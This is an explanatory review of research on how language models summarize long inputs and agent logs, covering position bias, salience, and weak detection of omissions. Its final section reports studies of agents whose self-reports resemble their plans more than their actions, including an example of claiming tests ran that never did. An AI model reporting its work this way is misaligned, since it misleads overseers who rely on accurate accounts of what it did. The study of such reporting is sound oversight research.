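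In *Context Rot* (2025), by contrast, Hong, Troynikov and Huber found no notable difference in accuracy between positions, though accuracy fell as the input grew. Their report for Chroma, which makes search software for AI systems, covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They wrote needles to answer questions such as what writing advice a college classmate had given, and placed each needle at 11 positions in inputs of eight lengths.

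As the input grew, accuracy fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. A typical distractor gave a college professor's advice when the question was about a classmate's. All 18 models also did better with the sentences of the surrounding text shuffled than in a sensible order, which Hong and colleagues could not explain. If this holds more widely, it could lower accuracy on logs, which have a strong order.

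They also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model answered questions better from the extracts. For models that could reason before answering, doing so improved results on both kinds of input, but a gap remained. These models are more than a year old, and the recent MRCR scores suggest that the best current ones lose less accuracy on long inputs. The comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a model will answer as accurately from a long input as from a short extract.

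Position did matter in one of the *Context Rot* experiments. Models had to copy a sequence in which one word was repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single odd word somewhere among the repeats. They placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning, especially in long sequences. Unlike the needle test, this task has no question that points to a place in the input, and the model must work through all of it. It also requires a very long output, which a summary doesn't, so the effect may come more from copying than from reading.

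Standing instructions are another kind of known content. Coding agents often start a session by reading a configuration file of rules to follow throughout. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested a rule to begin every function with a particular comment, placing it at five different positions in a 250-line file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent complied for 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% of functions, in order from the highest position in the file to the lowest. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.83).

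This null result rules out effects larger than about 6 points, but not smaller ones. A 250-line file is also short compared with a long session, so even its last line is near the start of everything the agent eventually reads.

McMillan found a stronger pattern within sessions, where the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. McMillan noticed this only during the analysis, and the pattern varied greatly between tasks. It is consistent with an instruction losing influence as more work follows it, but the experiment doesn't establish that cause.

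### From finding a fact to writing a summary

The retrieval evidence weakens the explanation that a summary is bad because the model couldn't retrieve part of the log. If a model can reliably answer questions about any part of a 300,000-token log, including the middle, it could still leave the join out of its summary, but not because it couldn't retrieve it.

A question helps the model a great deal, however, because it indicates that there is something to find and roughly what it looks like. Liu and colleagues showed how much this can help in a simpler task, where the model received a list of 300 random codes, each paired with another, and had to return the partner of one code. When the question came only after the list, the long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo found the partner 45.6% of the time with the pair at its worst position in the list. When the question came both before and after the list,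 the model was right every time. Causal masking prevents a model from using a question to process text that came before it. Repeating the question barely helped with the Wikipedia passages, though, so asking it early doesn't solve the problem in general.

The instruction "Summarize this run" gives almost no cue about what to look for, wherever it appears. For the migration log, "How many rows did call 140 write?" is a needle test, and a model like GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly answer 490,000. "Did the new table lose any customers?" is harder because the model has to find two numbers and compare them, but the question still directs it to the right subject. With "Summarize this run", nothing directs the model to those numbers unless it first generates the question about lost customers itself.

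The *Context Rot* result on similarity supports the same conclusion. Accuracy fell faster with input length when a question resembled its answer less, so length and position may matter more for a request that resembles no particular event. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments tested which events a model includes when it summarizes a log.

The scoring also differs. A retrieval test has one correct answer, and the model can include it without leaving anything else out. The migration summary has room for about 16 sentences, so including one event means leaving out another. A model could find any of the 300 calls on request and still use most of those sentences to describe the first 50.

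## How position affects what enters a summary

Position affects which events a model includes in a summary, but the favored position varies. Models from 2023 and 2024 often neglected the middle of their input or favored the opening. Newer models slightly favor the ending when they summarize whole novels. With sets of short documents or videos, the favored position depends on the model and the material. Most of these effects are small, but they become very large when a model tallies hundreds of items.

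### Tracing a summary sentence to its source

In a retrieval test, researchers know where the fact is because they put it there. To study a summary, they have to work out which part of the source each summary sentence came from. This is hard because a summary rewords its source and may combine several events in one sentence. For example, "Copied the customer table" could describe call 140 or the calls that prepared or checked the table.

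The simplest way to trace which parts of a source a summary draws on is to look for shared wording. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) took every pair of adjacent words in a summary, found where the same pair occurred in the source, and counted the matches in each twentieth of the source. This method misses paraphrases. In XSum, a collection of news articles with very short human summaries, more than 80% of the word pairs in the summaries do not occur in the article.

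Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, instead used a cross-encoder, a model that reads a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how closely their meanings match. They checked it against articles in which professional annotators had marked the sentences behind each summary. On XSum, 78% of the cross-encoder's choices were correct, compared with 50% for word pairs. Matching by word pairs also attributed too little of the summary to the beginning of the article and too much to the end, which can produce a false rise at the end of a position curve.

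In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of novels. For each chapter, they gave a language model the chapter and a numbered summary of the novel, and asked which summary sentences described events in that chapter. A sentence could match several chapters or none. Because the model read only one chapter at a time, the measurement didn't depend on the long-context ability they wanted to study.

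Two experts also matched the summaries of four novels by hand, and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers scored automatic methods against the experts' matches with F1, which combines how many of a method's matches are right with how many of the right matches it finds. A method based on shared words scored 22 out of 100. GPT-OSS 120b, which they chose for the full study, scored 80. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88 but cost much more to run. Even a good automatic alignment contains many errors, but these should mostly blur a position curve unless they cluster at one end.

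### Early evidence of a weak middle

People who read machine-written book summaries for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) noticed that the model tended to focus on earlier material. Ravaut and colleagues found the same preference in six later models, whose summaries of texts from ten collections drew more heavily on the first fifth of the source than human summaries did. This was partly because the models' context windows held only 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the end of the longest documents didn't fit. When the researchers considered only text that fit in the window, and matched whole sentences, the first and last tenths of that text supplied much more than their share of the summary content. All the models they tested on medical papers and television scripts showed a clear U-shaped pattern.

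News articles put the main facts first, so a good summary of one should draw on its opening, and a preference for the opening is not necessarily a bias. In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) therefore compared models with human writers. They defined position bias as the distance between two distributions, which show where in the source the model and human summaries got their content. By this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 had little bias on three of four collections. The exception was XSum, where the models had to reduce articles of up to 286 sentences to one or two. There the models relied heavily on the opening, while the human summaries seemed to draw evenly on the whole article.

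Rahimi and colleagues got the opposite result on XSum. Their cross-encoder matched the human summaries to content at a mean position of 0.31, where 0 is the start of the article and 1 is the end, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries to content at 0.37. Across five models and three collections, the models drew on content 0.03 to 0.10 later than human writers did. Both studies included GPT-3.5-Turbo, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the matching method, since Chhabra and colleagues relied on shared words. Summary lengths may also have differed.

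A summary can also cover the middle of its source but misstate it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested this by checking whether the source documents supported each summary sentence. To separate faithfulness from coverage, they matched each sentence with the document that supported it best. Suppose a summary has five true sentences, each about a different one of five documents. If a checker compared the whole summary with only one document, it would find support for one sentence in five, and the summary would look 80% false.

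On four of six document collections, most models' summaries were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. On a much longer collection of 100 documents, totalling about 88,000 words, summaries by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were also less faithful to the middle, but those by Gemini 1.5 Pro were most faithful to the middle.

Wan and colleagues then moved the most important documents to the start, middle or end of the input in tests with GPT-4o. On short scientific abstracts, faithfulness scores were 67.6, 62.1 and 68.2 out of 100, a small U-shape. On the 100-document collection, they were 62.7, 66.5 and 84.6, a strong advantage for the end. With sections of scientific papers, scores were slightly higher when the important sections were in the middle, although moving sections also disrupts a paper's argument. They suspect that models focus more on the end once the input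 is long enough. On several collections, faithfulness fell as they added documents and then rose again.

### Attempts to correct the imbalance

The simplest remedy Wan and colleagues tried with GPT-4o was an instruction to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents. Asking for the top or bottom usually made the summary more faithful to documents there. Asking for the middle helped on two collections, but on medical papers, asking for the top helped the middle more than asking for the middle did. Such instructions are also of little use to someone like the manager in the migration example, who doesn't know where the important event is.

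The more elaborate remedies made summaries less faithful than the plain prompt did on every collection. One was hierarchical merging, which summarizes each document separately and then merges the summaries. Ravaut and colleagues had found it more promising. Another was incremental updating, in which the model revises a running summary as it reads each new document. The model tended either to keep the old summary or to switch to the newest document, so this method favored the first and last documents. Wan and colleagues also summarized the documents in every possible order and had the model combine the results. Five documents have 120 possible orders, so this is impractical for a long log. They didn't tune their prompts rigorously, and better versions of these methods might work.

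### Summaries of whole novels

The study by Hicke and colleagues is the closest of these to summarizing a very long log. They compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models. The novels averaged 147,000 tokens, and the longest had 488,000. Each model summarized each novel with four prompts, two that included the full text and two that gave only the title and author. One prompt of each kind also included Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries. The models wrote 5,400 summaries in total.

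The table gives three measures. A chapter counts as skipped if no summary sentence matches it. Mean position runs from 0 at the start of the novel to 1 at the end. Skew is negative when the matches are concentrated in the second half.

| Summaries | Chapters skipped | Skew | Mean position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (Wikipedia) | 22% | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4, all four prompts | 17% | −0.19 | 0.57 |
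| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all four prompts | 24% | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Nine models, full text | 27% | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| Nine models, full text and guidelines | 27% | −0.16 | 0.56 |
| Nine models, title only | 42% | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Nine models, title and guidelines | 42% | −0.05 | 0.53 |

The models' summaries favored the ending more than the human writers' did, and more so when the models had the full text. This bias also tended to increase with model size. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, with a mean position of 0.49. The figures for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pool all four prompts, so half of the summaries come from prompts without the novel's text. When these two models were given the text, their mean position may have been higher than 0.57.

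The shift from 0.54 to 0.57 is small. It moves the center of the summary by about one chapter in a 32-chapter novel, the average length in this collection. But it could come from a noticeable change in one place, such as moving about 7% of a summary's content, or roughly one sentence in 16, from across the book to the last tenth. The detailed results fit this explanation, because human summaries drew fairly evenly on the whole novel, while GPT 5.4's had a spike at the very end.

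GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the human writers, so it did not make room for the ending by leaving out most of the book. The smallest models skipped 43–45% of chapters. GPT 5.4 also wrote longer summaries, averaging 49 sentences to the human writers' 38.5, and its average sentence matched more chapters, although a broad sentence can match a chapter without reporting anything important from it.

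Hicke and colleagues looked for a possible cause in the attention weights of the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open model. For four novels, they measured how much attention each chapter received while the model wrote each summary sentence. For 63% of sentences, the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. This figure was 86–95% for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, but only 25–33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. The guidelines improved the match for all four novels.

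The model seems to have more trouble attending to the right chapter in a long book, which could cause omissions and mistakes. This trouble is weaker evidence about the lean towards endings, because attending to the wrong chapters could favor any part of a novel. The model's summaries also had a mean position of 0.54, the same as the human ones.

### Whether endings deserve more space

The ending of a novel may matter more than the average chapter because it resolves the plot. Human summaries give this some support, since their mean position was also past the midpoint. But the two strongest models were 0.07 past the midpoint, compared with 0.04 for the human writers. If the human summaries are a fair standard, the importance of endings explains only part of the models' lean toward the end.

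Wikipedia summaries are an imperfect standard because they follow the site's conventions, and a model that gives the ending more space might be making a better choice. But if models had learned that a good plot summary dwells on the ending, they should also do this when writing from memory. Summaries written without the text in the prompt had a mean position of 0.53, which is evidence against that explanation. Reading the long text seems to add to the lean toward the ending. This comparison is also imperfect, because the summaries from memory were shorter and almost a quarter of their sentences matched no chapter, compared with 5–7% when the model had the text.

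Rahimi and colleagues also found that models drew on later parts of the source than human writers did, but interpreted this as more balanced coverage. That is reasonable for news, where human summaries concentrate on the opening, so a shift towards later text moves the summary closer to the middle. Human summaries of the novels were already centred past the midpoint, so the same shift makes coverage less balanced. A slight tendency to favour later text would explain both results, although the studies used different models and methods.

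### Changing the order of the same material

Researchers can test for position effects better by reordering separate documents than by reordering a novel's chapters, because moving the last chapter to the beginning would disrupt the story. With separate documents, any change in the summary after reordering must come from the order or from random variation.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model summarized each set in all six possible orders. Its summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first, and about equally close to the second and third. Position accounted for about 4–7% of the variation in this similarity. It had no significant effect on shared wording or on a measure of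 factual consistency.

Other evidence of a preference for the start is also modest. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of product reviews and media interviews were on average slightly more similar to the beginning of the source than to the middle or end. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports almost no effect from reordering left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, with differences typically below 0.02 on a measure of shared words. Ma's results suggest that this kind of measure can miss a change in emphasis, so the small differences are only weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

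When Rahimi and colleagues joined two documents and swapped their order, models usually drew more on a document when it came second. GPT-3.5-Turbo used 4.0 sentences from a news article when it came first and 4.8 when it came second. Of 15 combinations of model and collection, 11 showed a significant advantage for the second position and two showed a significant disadvantage, both with Llama 3.2. The researchers call these effects modest, though the change for GPT-3.5-Turbo is almost a fifth. Within each document, the models nearly always drew on the same parts regardless of the order.

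*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested nine models that can process video. Each model received two or four clips of up to two minutes and summarized each one. The researchers rotated the clips so that every clip appeared in every position, and measured what share of a human summary's content the model covered. The direction of the bias varied. With two short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered roughly a third more of the first than of the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro covered over 40% more of the second. With four videos, both models leaned only slightly towards the later ones. Each setting had only 27 groups of videos, so some of this variation is probably noise.

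For sets of four, Xu and colleagues also calculated

middle–edge gap = (mean coverage of positions 2 and 3) − (mean coverage of positions 1 and 4)

A negative gap means the middle did worse. The gap was negative in 38 of the 54 combinations of model and setting, but in only two of six for GPT-5.4 and three of six for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This measure is needed because a model can neglect the middle without favoring one end over the other. Mean position can also miss this, since a summary of only the first and last chapters of a novel would score about 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave extra space to both the beginnings and endings of novels, which its mean position of 0.56 does not reveal.

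Making the summary longer did not reliably help, and neither did an instruction to treat the videos equally. In one setting, the gap widened from −2.3 points with two sentences per video to −4.2 points with six, because the extra sentences added detail about the videos at the ends. The instruction sometimes evened out coverage by making the summaries of the first and last videos worse.

### Tallying many items

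Some summary sentences depend on many events. A model can reliably write "Most of the checks passed" only if it has taken account of all the checks. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested this ability with sets of 2,000 short items, such as sentences with a positive or negative tone. In each set, 55% of the items had one label and 45% the other, and the model had to name the more common label. The researchers used only items that two current models had labeled correctly one at a time.

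The order of the items strongly affected accuracy, though it should have made no difference. For each of the 15 models, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst of seven orders, and for some by about 90. Models generally did best when the items with the majority label came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle. Most orders had at most 30 runs per model, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large and consistent.

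The models' written reasoning suggests that they often judge the majority from the opening items. Chen and colleagues read 222 chains of reasoning that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the beginning, and it typically stopped within the first 200. A model that samples the opening will get the right answer only when the majority comes first. Written reasoning can leave out steps the model performs internally, so this explanation is plausible but not certain. Telling the model to process every item, or to count in groups, did not reliably help.

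With 100 or 200 items, the written reasoning included nearly all of them, but their order still affected accuracy. The migration log has 300 calls, just above that range, but each call is far longer than an item.

### How far novels resemble logs

The migration log is similar in length to the novels in the study by Hicke and colleagues. At 300,000 tokens, it is about twice as long as the average novel but shorter than the longest. Both the log and the novels describe events in an order that matters, and in both cases the model gets only a general request for a summary.

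The migration log is also harder to summarize than a novel because it has to be reduced by a factor of 750, while GPT 5.4 reduced the average novel by a factor of about 124. Models may also remember famous novels from training. Given only a title and author, the nine models wrote something that matched 58% of the chapters. They have no such memory of a new log, so their coverage of novels probably overstates how well they would cover it.

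Conversations may be a better comparison, because important information can come up anywhere. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly small models on conversations ranging from short exchanges to meetings of about 10,000 words, and looked for parts of each conversation with no close match in the summary. It found stronger position bias in the shorter conversations. Even its long meetings averaged about 20,000 tokens, a fifteenth of the length of the migration log.

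The log differs from a novel most in its ending. A novelist usually resolves the plot in the last chapters, so giving them extra attention does the reader little harm. The migration log ends with routine checks that all pass. A summary that favours the end would repeat that reassuring result, and one that favours the start would describe the original database. Either would leave less space for the join at call 140.

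## Which events a model treats as important

Position only partly explains what a summary includes. A model can include one event and leave out the one next to it in the log because it treats the first as more important. Asking a model which events it treats as important is unreliable, so researchers infer this from what it keeps when the summary's length is limited.

### Shortening the summary step by step

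The method assumes that a model drops the least important content first when the summary must be shorter. Suppose someone asks for summaries of the migration log in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. If the 20-word summary still mentions the failed connection, but only the 200-word summary gives the number of rows in the new table, the model treats the failure as more important than the row count.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) applied this method to 13 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models summarized medical trial abstracts, two kinds of sections from scientific papers, and meeting transcripts averaging about 10,800 words. GPT-4o read some of the summaries and proposed questions that most documents of the same kind would answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. Merging duplicates left 10 to 21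 questions for each kind of document.

A model then answered each question from the full document, and the researchers split each answer into single claims. They scored a summary on each question by

answerability = (claims in the full answer that the summary supports) / (all claims in the full answer)

If the full answer contains six claims and the summary supports three, the score is 0.5. If a question's score stays high as the summaries get shorter, the models treat that question as important.

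In summarizing medical trials, the models clearly prioritized what the trial was about and which condition it treated, which tended to appear even in 10-word summaries. The trial's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

How common a topic was did not predict how much of it the summaries kept. Only 26% of the trial abstracts discussed adverse effects, but when they did, the summaries kept a steady share of that information. This is mildly encouraging for rare events in logs. But "common" here means that many documents cover the topic, so the result doesn't show whether a model is more likely to include something repeated within one document, like the passing checks in the migration log.

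Different models chose similar content, and models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families. Newer and larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini. A second model's summary may therefore be a weak safeguard against omissions, since it could easily leave out the same event.

The method can miss important events in a log for two reasons. The questions came from summaries, so they wouldn't cover a topic that every model always left out. They also had to suit most documents of the same type, which excludes an event as specific as the join at call 140. The method also records what the summaries keep but not why, so it can't fully separate the effect of importance from that of position. For example, the models kept a study's purpose and implications well, but trial abstracts normally open with the purpose and close with the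 implications.

### What models say is important, and what people say

Trienes and colleagues also asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with the order of importance inferred from each model's own summaries, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4o-mini had the highest correlation, at 0.56, and the small model OLMo had the lowest, at 0.12. The ratings also changed between runs, while the order inferred from the summaries was almost identical each time, with an average correlation of 0.98. However, a baseline that selected content at random scored 0.92, because averaging over many documents makes almost any selection method look consistent.

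Eighteen people with relevant expertise rated the same questions, and their ratings correlated only weakly with what the models kept. The best model's correlation averaged 0.35 across the four kinds of document, compared with 0.22 for random selection. On medical trials, all three physicians gave the statistical results the top rating of 5. The models rated these results 4.0, but their summaries corresponded to a rating of only 2.5. For the trials' implications, the summaries corresponded to 4.6, while the physicians' rating was 2.0. One physician thought readers should draw their own conclusions.

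A model whose summaries include a study's conclusions more often than its numbers might also include "migration completed" more often than "490,000 rows written", although a log is a different kind of document from a study.

The results for meetings were better. What the models kept correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 to 0.59, close to the agreement among the human raters (0.60) and far above random selection (0.16). These figures are rough because there were only ten questions, but they are relevant here because a long meeting is the closest of the four to a log. Models may choose well when a document has familiar priorities, such as the decisions reached in a meeting, but a decisive error in an agent run often doesn't fit a familiar category.

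These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human judges, who didn't know which were which, rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, but found GPT-5.4's and Claude's more coherent than the human ones. A coherent summary can therefore seem better than its choice of content justifies.

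Even the strongest current models have trouble selecting what matters. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to rely on a model's approval of its own summary. Epoch's tasks required models to do research as well as report it, so the results are indirect evidence about summarizing a finished log.

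### Vivid content in repeated retellings

Psychologists study which details people find memorable with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and researchers track which details survive. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) used this method with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, gave it the result to shorten again, and ran five such chains for each of five experiments. The table shows the estimated difference in the share of content retained.

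| Content kept more often | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, such as a shoe strap that can sprain ankles | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 points |
| Social events, such as an affair | Nonsocial events, such as oversleeping | 32 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in myths | Other details | 8 points |
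| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 points |

ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively. In one such event, a man took an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. People showed all of these preferences in the original experiments. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model learned them from human writing, where such content is common.

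Most of the loss happened in the first retelling, so a single summary is enough to produce the bias. But each experiment used only one or two stories, and the large effect for threats came from statements about a consumer product. The researchers warned that the results might not apply to other models, though they thought later models, which they did not test, would probably share most of these preferences.

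It is still unclear how far these preferences carry over to current models. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* provides some related evidence. When models summarized product reviews, the most common change of tone was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6–7% of summaries by GPT-3.5-Turbo and the Llama models and 21% of those by a small Phi-3 model. The models may have dropped positive content more readily than negative content, or they may have toned down emotion in general.

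A model's preference for threats and bad news could help someone reading about an agent run, since they usually need the bad news. But it helps only if the log makes the bad news look bad, as the forty lines of error text at call 60 do. The line reporting 490,000 rows is also bad news, but it isn't worded as a problem.

### Why missing content is hard to notice

A second model can check a summary against its source, but models are much better at noticing added information than missing information. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, then gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens.

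The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on number sequences but only 30.9 on code. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code. Part of the gap may come from how conspicuously out of place the inserted lines were.

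Fu and colleagues suspect that attention is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. To test this, they put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had deleted something.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average | Average with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
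| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

The gains are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look, which would make the task easier for any reader. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for anyone looking for a single omission in a long text. Reasoning raised Claude's average by only 2.7 points and Gemini's by 7.6.

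These scores are old, and current models may do much better. In June 2026, the top score on the leaderboard for AbsenceBench, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, was still 71.2, with no newer models among the leaders. An agent that can run code could also find deleted lines with a simple comparison program, but that wouldn't work for a summary, because a summary rewords its source and is supposed to leave most of it out.

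Two studies from August 2026 come closer to that harder problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note based on it. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the model scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half. Across eight judge setups, the rate was 79–94% when the error was added or altered content and 50–63% when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

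These judges did not use extended reasoning. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission. It also flagged 6% of the intact notes.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers. Models reviewing the lists detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can question an answer that is on the list, but has to think of a missing one themselves. Similarly, someone reviewing the migration summary can check "all validation checks pass" against the log, but nothing in the summary prompts them to check call 140.

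### Conspicuous and quiet anomalies in a log

An anomaly in a log is conspicuous if its own text shows that something went wrong. A stack trace, the list of active function calls that a program prints when it crashes, is a typical example. An anomaly is quiet if its text looks normal and a reader can recognize the problem only by comparing it with something else. None of the experiments above used agent logs, so the following account of how models treat the two kinds is an inference.

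The failed connection at call 60 stands out because its error text is long and suggests the task might fail. People also ask about problems in almost any project, and the successful retry lets the model report a solution along with the problem. All of this should make the event more likely to appear in a short summary.

The join is easy to overlook in the log. The agent's wrong assumption that every customer had a sales region is even easier to overlook, because the agent may never have written it down. A summarizer would then have to infer the assumption from the command, by working out what it would do to a customer without a region.

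A check that the agent never ran is even harder to notice. The agent never compared the new table's row count with the 500,000 customers counted at call 12. A reviewer with both the log and the summary could in principle discover that the summary omits the join, but the comparison appears in neither text, so noticing its absence requires knowing what a careful migration includes. AbsenceBench is only a loose guide here because its models always had the complete version to compare with.

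Current models may do better than this suggests. Error messages often matter, so attending to them is a sensible default, and a model familiar with software work may treat a successful retry as trivial. Because migrations can lose rows, it may also check for a shortfall without being asked, though this is less likely when the request is general.

Trienes and colleagues advise users to state their priorities explicitly. The manager could ask for every step at which the number of customers changed, which would direct the model to call 140. This works only for problems someone has anticipated. If the company anticipates lost rows, it can also have the migration script compare the two counts and print a warning when they differ. The log would then contain a conspicuous line about the 10,000 missing customers, much as the marker in AbsenceBench gave models a token to find where a line was missing.

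## Agent reports that follow the expected story

When an agent summarizes its own run, it already has an expected version of events in the task it received and, usually, a plan it wrote. If the run departed from the plan, the agent can report the departure or describe something closer to what it had meant to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure this second behavior directly, using 5,851 developer sessions with 355,942 tool calls from a public collection called SWE-chat. Claude Code accounted for about 83% of the sessions.

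### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Prose and tool calls are hard to compare, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted the plan, the log and the self-report into sequences of actions, each labeled with one of six types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running a command or test), NETWORK, ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists or other agents) and OTHER. For the log, the tool's name and command determined the type. For the plan and the report, a small Claude model listed each intention or claim, and fixed rules assigned each one a type based on its wording.

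An agent's plan can be hard to identify because agents state plans both in prose and in structured task lists. In the 535 sessions with both, the two agreed poorly (an F1 of 0.275, where 1 is full agreement). Task lists tend to follow the user's request, while prose usually covers the next few steps in the code. The researchers combined the two. They also checked the model's list of intentions from the prose by hand and found that about a fifth weren't in the agent's text.

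### How much of the run a report covers

The first measure is the share of the log that the report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (tool calls that at least one claim refers to) / (all tool calls)

Omission averaged 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, which mostly reflects how short the reports are. The definition makes a high score almost unavoidable because each claim can match only one tool call. "Updated all twelve test files" would count as a reference to one call. A report with the median number of claims (four) and tool calls (59) can't score below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93.

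For the second measure, a model read only the self-report and listed the action types it implied. The researchers compared this list with the log, counting how many actions of each type the two had in common:

recoverability = 2 × (actions in common) / (actions listed + actions in the log)

The mean score was 0.202 and the median 0.143. Brevity also explains much of why these scores are low. A model that correctly listed five of the 59 actions in a log would score 10/64, or 0.156.

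Neither measure varied much with how the session went. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and recoverability had almost no correlation with how far the agent had strayed from its plan. A manager therefore can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that the run went badly, because reports on successful runs are about as incomplete.

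Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recorded which tool calls each report referred to, so their data could show whether agents favor the start or end of their own runs, but their published results don't break down omissions by position.

### When a report resembles the plan

To measure smoothing, the researchers first measured how far each run departed from its plan. They used the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in two sequences, with or without other actions in between:

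divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (length of plan)

They then compared the report with the plan and with the log:

repair index = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / (length of report)

A positive repair index means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. For example, an agent might plan to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests, but never run them. The table shows two reports the agent might write.

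| Record | Content | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the settings, edit them, run the tests | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | Two reads, an edit, another read, another edit | READ, READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE |
| Report A | "Read the settings, edited them and ran the tests" | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Report B | "Read the settings and edited them twice" | READ, WRITE, WRITE |

Two of the three planned actions appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Report A shares three actions with the plan and two with the log, which gives a repair index of (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. Report B shares two with the plan and three with the log, so its index is −0.33.

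In the real sessions, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents never carried out about 28% of their planned steps. Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the repair index had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7%, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Reports were typically closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

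Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If divergence is zero, every planned action appears in the log in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the repair index can't be positive. More generally, each planned action missing from the log can raise LCS(report, plan) above LCS(report, log) by at most one. The index therefore can't exceed

divergence × (length of plan) / (length of report)

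This ceiling rises with divergence, so the correlation could be positive even if agents had no tendency to follow their plans when reporting. The researchers controlled for the lengths of all three sequences and the slope hardly changed, but this control doesn't remove the ceiling. Repeating the calculation with reports borrowed from other sessions would show how much of the correlation is due to the ceiling.

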